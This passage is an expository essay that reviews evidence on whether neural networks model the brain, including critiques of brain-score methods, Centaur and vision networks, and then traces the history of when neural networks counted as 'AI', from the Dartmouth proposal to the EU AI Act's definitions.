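A more serious problem was how Schrimpf and colleagues had divided the data. They had shuffled the sentences, so sentences from the same passage could end up in both the fitting data and the test data. Brain activity drifts slowly, so responses to neighbouring sentences resemble each other whatever the sentences say. If the signal happens to run high throughout a four-sentence passage and three of the sentences are in the fitting data, a model can predict the response to the fourth just from the fact that it belongs to the same passage.

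In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) built a model that encodes only which moments are close together in time, and nothing about language. On the shuffled data, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL, or better. It accounted for over 80% of what GPT-2 XL predicted on the passages, over half on the sentences and nearly everything on the stories.

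When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories, this model's score fell to zero, as it should. GPT-2 XL still predicted something, but the other findings changed:

- On the passages, the middle layers of GPT-2 XL now did best. With shuffled data they had done worst.
- Among models that take context into account, better next-word prediction no longer reliably went with a higher brain score.
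- Position in the text, the rate of words and, for the passages, a fixed list of numbers for each word accounted for over 80% of what GPT-2 XL predicted in every dataset.
- Position and word rate alone accounted for over 98% of what the untrained network predicted.

A network with random weights could pick up sentence length. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) traced this to the nonlinear function in the units in an earlier paper on the same data, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* The rectifier is a simple example. The inputs −1 and 1 average zero, but the rectifier turns them into 0 and 1, which average 0.5. If every word adds a positive amount on average and the researchers sum over the words, longer sentences get larger totals. In that paper, sentence length, sentence position and fixed word vectors predicted 3.2% of the variance in the passage data, compared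 with 3.4% for GPT-2 XL.

These results overturn the main conclusions of the 2021 paper on its own data, but they don't show that the brain responds to the simple features themselves. Activity in many of the electrodes rises during a sentence, which seems to reflect the brain building up the sentence's meaning, so "position" may be a stand-in for that process. The datasets can't distinguish between the two explanations.

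These criticisms don't discredit the whole field either. Only one of the 28 studies that Hadidi and colleagues reviewed on other datasets had shuffled its data. The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, who works on such models, reviewed a draft in *Open reviews* (2025). He called its criticism of the method "unequivocally correct" but warned against throwing "the baby out with the bathwater". The link between next-word prediction and brain scores appears in larger studies, including one that scanned 100 people and another in which each person listened to five hours of stories.

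*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports that larger language models and longer contexts give a better match to brain activity. Early layers best predict the brain's early response to each word and deeper layers best predict its later response, whether or not the word was easy to guess. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found similar fits in Chinese, English and French. Its results also count against the idea that next-word prediction explains the match, because the models' predictions improved steadily up to the last layer while the middle layers fitted the brain best. A network that predicts words well has to keep track of topic and grammar, and a brain may need to do the same to understand language, whether or not it is trying to predict.

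The models also predict some brain responses poorly. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found two main themes in these responses: social and emotional understanding, and physical common sense. Further training GPT-2 XL on texts about these themes improved the fit.

### Centaur

Other researchers tried to match people's behaviour directly. In July 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur in *Nature*. They started from Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. Centaur learned to predict each person's next choice from the instructions and everything that person had done so far.

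They tested it on people whose data it hadn't seen. It typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the models psychologists had designed for those experiments. It did better than those models in all but one experiment. It also worked with changed cover stories and some new kinds of task. After the extra training, its internal values predicted brain scans better than before, although the training had used no scans.

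Critics objected that Centaur predicts people's behavior without working as people do. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people manage about seven. Researchers at Zhejiang University replaced the task descriptions with an instruction to choose option A. A person would have chosen A, but Centaur mostly kept giving the answers that fitted the original experiment.

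Sabrina Namazova, Sebastian Musslick and colleagues pointed out that the main test gives Centaur a person's real earlier choices before it predicts the next one. Those choices reveal a lot, since someone who has picked the left-hand option nine times will probably pick it again. When Centaur has to produce a whole session by itself, relying on its own earlier choices, its behaviour differs systematically from people's.

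Centaur therefore predicts behaviour very well in experiments like those in its training data. Psychologists can use it to find out how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and how much of that their own theories leave unexplained. But the digit test is a serious problem for anyone who offers Centaur as a theory of the mind, because limited memory is among the best-established facts about people.

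### Can a network predict the brain for the wrong reasons?

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) had already raised this objection to vision networks, arguing that the usual benchmarks don't test which features produce the good predictions. For example, a neuron might respond to the shape of an elephant while a network unit responds to wrinkled grey skin. In ordinary photographs the shape and the skin appear together, so the unit predicts the neuron very well. An experimenter can separate them with a picture of a cat filled in with elephant skin.

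Robert Geirhos and colleagues had done this in 2019. When an image's shape and texture conflicted, and the answer matched one of them, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and a standard network about 22%. Bowers and colleagues listed many other psychological findings that networks fail to reproduce. They concluded that modellers should try to explain the results of experiments that change one thing to test a hypothesis, instead of competing to make the best predictions.

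The replies disagreed about how much this matters. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, called networks a language for expressing hypotheses. On this view, the elephant-skin cat refutes one network with one kind of training, and researchers can propose another. Golan and Taylor's group is right, as newer networks show. A network with 22 billion weights, which Google described in 2023, classified such images by shape 87% of the time. But because networks can express almost any hypothesis, one network's fit to the data isn't evidence for networks in general.

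Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, accepted the main criticism. They reported that networks' strategies were moving further from people's as the networks became larger and more accurate, the opposite of the trend Yamins and colleagues had found among much weaker networks. They thought different training data and learning methods could reverse this divergence. Another reply objected that the critics had no better model to offer.

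In their response, Bowers and colleagues denied that they wanted to abandon networks. They wanted models that explain, and said that marketing networks as the best models of vision encourages people to emphasise similarities and play down differences. The dispute is partly about what a model is for, but the elephant example doesn't depend on that question. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (Error Statistics, 2026) explains that data support a claim only if the method could have shown the claim to be false. A network would score about as well on ordinary photographs whether it used shape or texture, so a high score doesn't show which it used.

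### Function, mechanism and learning

Today's networks and brains plainly overlap in what they can do. Participants in the workshop behind *NeuroAI and Beyond* said language models match or exceed human performance on diverse language tasks, but that small changes to a problem could make the models fail where people would cope.

If networks and people found the same problems hard, that would be better evidence of likeness than if they could solve the same problems. Andrea de Varda and colleagues found that people tend to take longer over problems for which a reasoning model writes more steps before answering. But Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that this treats a correlation as causal. A sum with more digits takes longer by almost any method, so people and models may find the same problems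 hard mainly because of the problems themselves, even if they solve them differently.

*Mechanism* is how the system does the task. Researchers have begun to test it more strictly. One test uses the similarities between brain areas. Suppose that in every person's brain, the activity of area A closely resembles that of area B and only slightly resembles that of area C. A network layer that really works like area A should then also resemble B closely and C slightly. *Only Brains Align with Brains*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, found that these patterns are very stable from one person to the next, but that even top-ranked vision networks often fail to reproduce them. Networks with nearly equal scores on the usual test scored very differently on this one.

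*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) combined a test of this kind with several others for language models, and none of 146 comparisons passed. Control models, such as ones with scrambled features, explained every apparent match. On one of the three main datasets, one person's brain also failed as a model of another's, so a language model's failure there shows little. The results on the other two are stronger evidence, but other researchers haven't yet replicated them.

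A network can therefore represent some of the same information as a brain area even if no one has shown that it computes that information in the same way. The finding about the order of layers is the best evidence for a shared process in language, but it is indirect, because any system that works from simple features to complex ones would probably show a similar order.

These tests provide very little evidence about *learning*, because they compare a finished network with an adult brain. Yamins and colleagues drew the weights of their first networks at random within set limits and kept the accurate ones, which nobody proposes as a theory of how a monkey learns to see. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a result that seems more relevant. Models trained on about as many words as a child hears fitted the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. But that work used the same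 shuffled data as Schrimpf and colleagues, so someone needs to repeat it with whole passages held out.

Researchers have made more progress on what a brain might be learning *to do*. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* (2026) describes a network built as a model of visual cortex and trained to predict the next moment of its visual input. Its units came to resemble cells in several areas, including cells that respond to the overall direction of a moving pattern, and it matched recordings from mouse visual cortex better than the alternatives the researchers tried. Unlike Rosenblatt's perceptron, such a network doesn't need to be given the right answers separately, because the next input is the right answer. The match supports the idea that prediction is a goal of visual learning, but it doesn't show which changes at the synapses would achieve it.

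## When did neural networks count as AI?

The phrase "artificial intelligence" first appeared in a funding proposal dated 31 August 1955 that covered neural networks among other subjects. By the early 1980s, a student could work through a leading AI textbook without reading about them. Today many people use "AI" to mean little besides neural networks.

### The Dartmouth proposal

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) listed neural networks as one of seven aspects of the artificial intelligence problem, along with topics such as getting computers to use language. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote it to propose a two-month meeting of about ten people in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate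 it. Under the heading "Neuron Nets", they asked how to arrange a set of hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts. They credited the existing work to Rashevsky's group, McCulloch and Pitts, Uttley, Farley and Clark, Minsky, and Rochester and Holland, and said that it needed more theory.

Those names include many of the people who had tried to model the brain with networks in the previous decade. Two of the four proposers had done so, and McCarthy listed "the relation of a brain model to its environment" among the questions he had worked on. Neural networks were therefore part of AI from the start, before Rosenblatt described the perceptron and before he denied that AI was his main concern.

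The Dartmouth meeting did little for neural networks, though. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) recalled that the Rockefeller Foundation gave half the $15,000 he had asked for, that most people came only for short periods, and that they did no real joint work. The only results from running programs came from Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw, whose program proved theorems in logic, and from Arthur Samuel, whose program learned checkers. Rochester, whose IBM team had been simulating Hebb's cell assemblies, took up Minsky's idea for a program that would prove geometry theorems using a diagram.

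### Why McCarthy wanted a new name

About thirty years later, McCarthy gave two reasons for choosing the name "artificial intelligence". The first was that he wanted an ambitious name. He and Shannon had been collecting papers on intelligent machines for a book, and Shannon insisted on the modest title *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so for the summer project he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast".

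The second was cybernetics. In a review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy wrote that one reason for the term was to escape association with that field, because its "concentration on analog feedback seemed misguided". A machine that uses feedback measures how far it is from its goal and uses the error to correct itself, as a thermostat does. McCarthy also wanted to avoid having to accept Norbert Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

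He thought the two groups also differed in method. He wrote that Dartmouth was the first time people publicly emphasised that the way to AI was to program computers, not to build special machines, and that neither Wiener nor McCulloch had thought in those terms. This is a fair description of Wiener and McCulloch, but it doesn't separate AI from neural networks, because Rochester's cell assemblies, Farley and Clark's network and Rosenblatt's first perceptrons were all computer programs.

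In *Neurons Spike Back*, a history of the rivalry between symbolic AI and connectionism, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) go further and say that McCarthy and Minsky coined the term "artificial intelligence" to oppose the connectionism of early cybernetics. Their evidence is mostly McCarthy's remark about Wiener, which is about feedback and personalities. The proposal has a section on neural networks and doesn't criticize them. McCarthy's approach to intelligence did differ from McCulloch's, as he said in the review, but in 1955 he was still recruiting people who modelled nerves.

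Many of those who came to Dartmouth balked at the name "artificial intelligence," according to a passage from Pamela McCorduck's history of the field quoted in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*. Newell and Simon kept calling their work "complex information processing" for some years.

### How the field narrowed

In the early 1960s people who worked on neural networks and people who worked on symbolic programs still attended the same conferences. Newell remembered the period as "one big, somewhat chaotic, scientific happening". In a 1983 essay, which Olazaran (1991) discusses in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Newell described how researchers then sorted themselves by four choices:

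- whether to work with symbols or with continuously varying quantities
- whether to study problem solving or the recognition of patterns
- whether to look to psychology or to neurophysiology
- whether to build programs that perform well or systems that learn

The people who kept the name AI mostly took the first option in each case, and neural network researchers mostly took the second. Newell thought the split was essentially complete by 1965, though he couldn't find an event to mark it. He also noticed that the AI researchers ended up in computer science departments and the neural network researchers in electrical engineering departments, as the historian Thomas Haigh reports in *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM.

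Newell was on the winning side, and his list leaves out money. Cardon and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1964 and 1974 a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI funding from the Air Force and from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They also had access to large computers, which were scarce. McCarthy attributed their good fortune to timing, since ARPA had new money to spend just when they were ready to ask for it. He said AI would have grown much more slowly if they had needed to persuade committees of physicists and psychologists. The same few people therefore founded the laboratories, trained the students and decided which topics were central, while neural network research had no comparable funder.

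Minsky had moved away from neural networks by then. In a long survey of AI published in 1961, he doubted that a perceptron with random connections could ever learn to recognise, for instance, all figures made of two separate parts. He and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who joined him at MIT, spent much of the 1960s turning such doubts into theorems, which they published in 1969 as *Perceptrons*.

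### What one threshold unit can't do

The best-known example is exclusive OR, or XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a single threshold unit outputs 1 whenever its total, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, is above zero:

| Inputs | Total | For XOR, the total must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | b | zero or less |
| 1, 0 | w₁ + b | above zero |
| 0, 1 | w₂ + b | above zero |
| 1, 1 | w₁ + w₂ + b | zero or less |

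The two middle totals add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the first and last. But to compute XOR, the middle pair must add up to more than zero and the other pair to zero or less, so no choice of weights and bias works.

Adding one hidden unit h, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, solves the problem. If the output unit's total is x₁ + x₂ − 2h − 0.5, the totals for the four cases are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, as required.

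All of this was already known in 1969. In a 1961 review, published in the same volume as Minsky's survey, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the limits of a single layer and noted that they get worse quickly as inputs are added. With two on-or-off inputs, one unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions. With three it can compute 104 of 256, and with four only 1,882 of 65,536. Hawkins also wrote that extra layers would remove the limits, but that nobody had found a general rule for training them.

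XOR wasn't really a problem for Rosenblatt's perceptrons either, because they had a layer of association units in front of the trainable connections, and one of these could serve as h. Minsky and Papert therefore asked what a perceptron can do if each association unit is connected to only some of the points on the retina. They proved, for example, that a perceptron can compute *parity*, meaning whether the number of lit points is odd, only if at least one association unit is connected to every point.

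If every association unit lacks a connection to at least one point, a perceptron cannot correctly tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even for every picture. To see why, add up its totals for all the even pictures and subtract its totals for all the odd ones. For each association unit, the pictures can be paired so that the two in a pair differ only at a point the unit is not connected to. One picture in each pair is even and the other is odd, but the unit responds the same way to both, so its contributions cancel and the result is zero. If the perceptron were always correct, every odd picture would have a total above zero and every even picture a total of zero or less, so the result would have to be below zero.

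With two points, parity is XOR. On a retina of 400 points, computing parity requires a unit with at least 400 connections, whereas the units in Rosenblatt's simulation had ten. Minsky and Papert found a similar obstacle in telling whether a figure is in one piece. These were serious results about how many connections such machines need, but they didn't apply to networks in which several layers learn. Minsky and Papert were pessimistic about those networks too, but only on intuition.

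### Did the book kill the research?

People often credit Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* with ending the perceptron's generous funding, according to a page from the Open University. In 1981 Minsky himself told the journalist Jeremy Bernstein that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". He explained that he and Papert had settled all the easy conjectures, which left nothing for students to do, and that ten years had gone by without another significant paper. This was an exaggeration, since Werbos and Fukushima did important work in those ten years.

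In 1989 Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that two of the three American projects he studied had given up several years before the book came out. Widrow's group at Stanford had tried to train networks with more than one adjustable layer. Widrow recalled, roughly, "We tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded." By about 1965 he was having much more success using a single unit without a threshold as a filter that let an antenna ignore jamming, so he moved to that. At the Stanford Research Institute, Charles Rosen's group built a series of perceptron-like machines called Minos. Rosen recalled that money was running out and that each small advance was getting harder. Nils Nilsson, a group member, said that around 1965 or 1966 they thought they "had reached pretty much as far as we could go". The group then turned to symbolic AI.

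Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons in his last years, including one named Tobermory, after the talking cat in a Saki short story, which was supposed to see a mouse run across the room and announce it out loud. But his funding collapsed. At a tribute after his death in 1971, a Cornell colleague said that Rosenblatt's grants had "melted like summer snow" and blamed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Pentagon's 1970 research budget to work with direct military relevance. ARPA already preferred symbolic AI, and the Office of Naval Research, his old sponsor, had lost faith in large perceptron projects. Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* appeared during the same period, so it is hard to say how much of his trouble the book caused.

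According to Olazaran, Minsky and Papert's book settled the matter for everyone else. David Block, Rosenblatt's colleague, objected in a 1970 review that they had analysed a machine no perceptron enthusiast would consider typical, and that perceptrons' potential was "still mostly unexplored". Few people listened, and readers took theorems about one layer of trainable weights as showing the limits of neural networks in general. In 1976 Newell and Simon counted the absence of a specific rival theory as evidence for their own view that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols.

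In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) gave a mixed answer to whether he and Minsky had tried to kill connectionism. He told the usual story as a fairy tale, with himself and Minsky as the huntsman sent to murder Snow White. He admitted to "some hostility" and to thinking that misguided attempts at practical applications were wasting money and talent, but he denied that killing the research was the point. He said that more than half of their book, *Perceptrons*, was about surprising things that perceptrons can do. AI researchers, he argued, had treated it as proof that networks were universally bad because their culture favored explaining everything with one mechanism.

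Olazaran points out that Papert had a reason to say this in 1988, when neural networks were fashionable again. Minsky had made his boast in 1981, when they were out of fashion. Each statement suited the fashion of its time, so neither is very good evidence about 1969.

The dates of the other events are better evidence, and they favour the view that the book arrived late. Researchers had hit a real technical obstacle, since nobody could reliably train hidden layers. Olazaran would describe this differently, because he holds that one side's technical superiority is the result of a controversy, not its cause. His own interviews suggest otherwise, at least about the decision to stop. Widrow said he quit because he couldn't solve the problem. Olazaran's approach works better for what came afterwards, when people still believed the problem was hopeless and based that belief on a book that hadn't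 shown it.

### Missing from the textbooks

Neural networks disappeared even though AI was growing. In the slides for his talk *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh notes that membership of the main American society for AI researchers in computing rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, and he denies that there was any "AI winter" in the 1970s. As the field grew, it needed textbooks, and Haigh looked at what they taught.

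*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. Their eight authors all had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had written their doctorates under Minsky. The most widely used textbook was by Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory. Winston worked on learning and vision, which neural networks now dominate, but his textbook never mentioned them. Elaine Rich's rival 1983 textbook gave them two sentences, in which she said that attempts to build learning programs from random networks had not had "any degree of success" and that she would not discuss them further.

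Haigh concludes that the major textbooks dealt entirely with symbolic methods. This is true of the general ones, but one of his seven, Richard Duda and Peter Hart's 1973 book on pattern recognition, teaches the learning rules of Rosenblatt and of Widrow and Hoff. The perceptron's learning rule thus survived as a technique for classifying patterns. Duda and Hart had both belonged to the Minos group, as had Nilsson. Although Nilsson had helped build perceptrons, he left them out of his 1980 textbook, *Principles of Artificial Intelligence*, which became a standard account of AI and one of the main competitors to Winston's textbook.

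These textbooks reached many people. In 1968 the main American computing society recommended AI as an advanced option for a few students, and by 1991 it recommended that every computer science student learn some. Students who took an AI course in the 1980s learned that AI meant search, logic and knowledge representation.

### Back under other names

The people who revived neural networks in the 1980s mostly worked outside AI. Hopfield was a physicist and Rumelhart a psychologist. Hinton, unusually, had a doctorate in AI, from Edinburgh. In 1987 the researchers started their own conference, on neural information processing systems, and by the 2010s it was much larger than the main American AI conference.

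Neural network researchers at first kept away from the AI societies because symbolic AI dominated them. They soon had another reason, the collapse at the end of the 1980s of the market for expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Companies and governments had spent heavily on these systems during the decade. In 1984 Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, had imagined such a collapse, in which "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 until about 1999. A chart of word frequencies in Haigh's column shows that mentions of "artificial intelligence" had fallen to less than a third of their peak by 2010 and were still declining.

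Researchers in other fields had the same incentive to choose names carefully. In the 1970s ARPA classed its speech recognition programme as AI. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM, which got the best results by fitting a statistical model to huge amounts of text, didn't use the term. In 2011 IBM did use it for Watson, a program that won a television quiz by finding statistically likely answers. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, this shows how unstable the category has been. It also suggests that the use of the label depended more on institutions and fashions than on techniques.

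Even so, some AI researchers welcomed neural networks back well before the boom. As a student in 1994, Haigh helped write a profile of the AI group at the University of Manchester. The group's professor described AI as mostly "thrashing around", with perhaps three islands of success, and named neural networks as the most recent. Two of the group's seven members worked on them. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave neural networks one of the 27 chapters in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which soon became the standard textbook. If we judge by textbooks, neural networks returned to AI in the mid-1990s.

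Neural networks then went out of favour again, this time among machine learning researchers. Cardon and colleagues describe 1995 to 2007 as lean years, when conferences rejected papers on neural networks and little institutional money was available except from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. A computer vision researcher told them that when LeCun visited the researcher's laboratory in those years, nobody wanted to have lunch with him. The usual complaint was that neural networks weren't *convex*. A support vector machine's error has a single lowest level, which a standard training method is certain to find, whereas a neural network's error can have many low points, and training may stop at a poor one. LeCun replied that the networks worked anyway, and accused his colleagues of an epidemic of "convexitis". When the neural information processing conference turned down their proposals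 in 2007, he and his allies held their own meeting at a nearby hotel.

### AlexNet and the return of the word

The reversal came in October 2012, when Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's network, now called AlexNet, won the ImageNet competition. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Programs could make five guesses for each new photograph, out of 1,000 categories, and all five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs. The leading entries usually differed by a fraction of a percentage point, so a winning margin of nearly eleven points amazed people.

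Cardon and colleagues open their article with an unnamed researcher's eyewitness account of the announcement. The witness describes a room of experts who had refined their methods for ten years and who objected that such a network couldn't possibly work. When someone asked LeCun whether these models were fundamentally different from his models of the 1980s, he supposedly answered that they were exactly the same. The witness's figure for the error, 17%, is approximate, so the other details may be too.

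AlexNet changed people's minds about neural networks, but they weren't immediately counted as AI. The AlexNet paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used "deep convolutional neural networks" in its title, not "AI". In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, had invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, and few were interested. He later wrote that many of them would be surprised and perhaps irritated to have their work called AI, because they associated AI with a long list of failed ideas. In a 2015 review in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton still wrote of problems that had "resisted the best attempts of the artificial intelligence community", as if they were not part of that community.

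Companies were quicker to adopt the term AI. Facebook set up an AI research laboratory under LeCun in 2013. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, which had described its business as AI from the start. OpenAI took its name in 2015, and Google began to present its research as Google AI in 2018. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville called deep learning an approach to AI in their 2016 textbook. The change seems to have happened mainly between 2013 and 2018, though no single date fits everyone. Most of the public probably adopted the term after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

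In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh says Wooldridge's remark was already out of date when it appeared in 2021. He asks why neural network researchers took an old, tarnished name when the computer industry normally invents new ones, and he is convinced that the answer lies in popular culture. "Machine learning" sounds technical, but everyone has met artificial intelligence in films and novels. He argues that if people were warned that large language models will kill us all, they would ask how, but they would need no explanation if the warning were about AI. Haigh thinks the label misleads customers, and his account of why it spread is part of that criticism.

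His explanation is plausible for investors and the public, but less so for the researchers, because some of them had never stopped using the term "AI". Bengio and LeCun published the chapter "Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI" in 2007, and Bengio published a long survey, "Learning Deep Architectures for AI", two years later. At the time, the term brought no money. Bengio and LeCun apparently wanted what the Dartmouth proposers had wanted, and they expected to achieve it with neural networks. Others could safely say the same once neural networks had succeeded and rich companies were hiring researchers.

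### Counting publications

Cardon and colleagues also tried to trace the rivalry in numbers. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a large database of academic publications, for two sets of terms:

| Set | Examples of search terms | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Connectionist | "artificial neural network", "perceptron", "deep learning", "backprop" | 106,278 |
| Symbolic | "expert system", "knowledge representation", "theorem prover", "minimax", "lisp" | 65,522 |

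They then counted the earlier works that these publications cite and, for each period from 1935 to 2005, divided the connectionist set's count by the symbolic set's. The ratio favours connectionism in the 1940s and 1950s. Symbolic work gains ground from the early 1960s and leads until about 1990, and connectionism is clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s.

The middle of the curve fits the other evidence well and supports the view that neural networks were losing before 1969. The end is harder to interpret, because it shows connectionism as dominant from the mid-1990s, when conferences were rejecting its papers. A likely explanation is that the curve places cited works by their own publication dates, not by the dates of the papers that cite them. A network design from 1997 that everyone ignored until 2013 raises the curve in 1997. So the curve partly shows which old work was useful to researchers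 in the 2010s, and this also applies to the early lead of McCulloch, Pitts and Rosenblatt. Neural networks also had many users in engineering who didn't care whether machine learning conferences accepted work on them.

The search terms are also imprecise. The symbolic set includes irrelevant papers because "minimax" is also a term in statistics, programmers use search trees for many things unrelated to AI, and "lisp" is also a speech impediment. The connectionist terms miss papers that use only the term "neural network", and neither set includes support vector machines. With different terms, the lines might cross at different dates.

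Most importantly, the two sets are defined by technique, so they don't show what researchers called the work. A third search gives some evidence of that, because Cardon and colleagues found only 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence". Even if all of them were in the connectionist set, 74% of that set would not mention AI in the fields searched, such as titles and abstracts. The same calculation for the symbolic set gives at least 58%. Specialists on both sides mostly didn't use the label. The publications that did use it cite two distinct groups of researchers, one including Hinton, LeCun and Rumelhart and the other including McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon.

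Cardon and colleagues also quote Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, who in 2018 called it "an interesting reversal" that Wiener's intellectual agenda now dominates "under the banner of McCarthy's terminology". Jordan is right about the name, which McCarthy chose partly to get away from Wiener. He is also largely right about the method, since a network that adjusts its weights to reduce its error is closer to Wiener's self-correcting machines than to a program that proves theorems. But Wiener wanted one science of animals and machines, and most engineers who train networks have no interest in animals. They also train networks by programming digital computers, as McCarthy had recommended.

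## Does this history show that neural networks are, or are not, AI?

The people who decided what counted as AI included neural networks, then excluded them, then included them again, usually without defining "AI". Anyone using this history to prove that neural networks are or aren't AI needs to define the term. There are several definitions, and some simple cases count as AI under one but not another.

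### What the definitions require

In the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy and colleagues proposed machines that would use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They didn't formally define AI, but by that standard a machine counts as AI if it simulates some feature of learning or intelligence. They mentioned the human brain once, to say that the computers of the time might be too slow and too small to simulate many of its higher functions. They thought the bigger obstacle was that people couldn't yet write good enough programs.

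Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook opens with a section called *What Is AI?*. It sorts the field's aims by whether researchers want a machine to match people or to be rational, meaning roughly that it does the right thing, and by whether they are interested in thought or behaviour. This gives four approaches, and the one that has prevailed is to build *rational agents*, systems that act to get the best outcome they can expect. Like Oettinger in 1955, Russell and Norvig compare this with flight, and they add that no aeronautics textbook gives the field's goal as making machines that can fool pigeons. The brain matters mainly to the approach that aims to build programs that think as people do, which uses brain imaging as one of three ways to find out how people think.

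Governments, by contrast, need a definition to know which products their rules cover. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, revised its definition in 2023. It now defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction, text or a decision, that can affect its surroundings. Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same words, and adds that the system must have some autonomy and may, but needn't, keep adapting after release.

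The Act applies only to AI systems, so companies wanted to know which systems count. The European Commission approved draft guidelines on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. The final version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), distinguishes AI systems from other software mainly by whether they "infer". The two families of techniques that qualify are machine learning and reasoning from knowledge that people have encoded, for instance as rules and facts. Software that only carries out rules that people wrote doesn't qualify. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

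### Five systems under four definitions

The table shows how these definitions apply to a hand-wired McCulloch-Pitts net, such as the one for the heat illusion, and to four other systems. Some of the entries are judgement calls.

| System | 1955 proposal | Russell and Norvig | OECD | EU Act with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-wired McCulloch-Pitts net | Yes, "neuron nets" were a listed topic | Barely, as an agent with fixed reflexes | Doubtful | Probably not |
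| Perceptron | Yes, it learns to sort shapes | Yes, as machine learning | Yes | Unclear |
| Linear regression | Doubtful | Yes, as a way of learning from examples | Yes, on the wording | No |
| Expert system for medical diagnosis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Current language model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hand-wired net is hard to classify. Its designer fixed every response in advance, which seems to put it among the programs that only carry out human rules. But an expert system also runs on rules that people wrote, and the Commission counts it as AI because it draws conclusions from them. A net of AND and OR units draws conclusions from its inputs too. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (Data Protection Report, 2025), a legal commentary on the draft, says the examples "appear to lack an obvious underlying logic", especially on this point.

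The final text has the same problem. The European Commission gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". It lists search among the techniques of AI, but excludes a chess program that searches by minimax, which assumes that each player will make their best move. Cardon and colleagues had used "minimax" as a search term to find symbolic AI.

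The OECD's wording covers linear regression, the least-squares fitting that Schmidhuber counts as an early neural network. The Commission excludes it because it says such methods don't go beyond "basic data processing", though the passage is muddled and partly about systems for speeding them up. This makes the perceptron doubtful too, because its response unit draws the same kind of boundary as logistic regression, a close relative of linear regression that the Commission also excludes. Another passage excludes any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* rightly objects to this, because a system can perform poorly and still be AI.

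History enters the guidelines in one place, where the Commission suggests that long and established use may be a sign that a method is only basic data processing. According to Communications of the ACM, Bell Labs' digit-reading networks went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. By that sign alone, a neural network that reads cheques might be ceasing to be AI, which can't be what the Commission intended.

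None of these definitions requires an AI system to resemble a brain. The Commission comes closest to biology when it allows that biological systems can count as "machine-based" if they compute. The two brain models in the table qualify less clearly as AI than the expert system, which nobody proposed as a model of neurons.

### "They began as brain models, so they are AI"

People who use the history to defend the label can argue like this:

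- Researchers built the first neural networks as models of the brain.
- A machine that someone builds as a model of the brain is artificial intelligence.
- Today's networks belong to the same family.
- Therefore, today's networks are AI.

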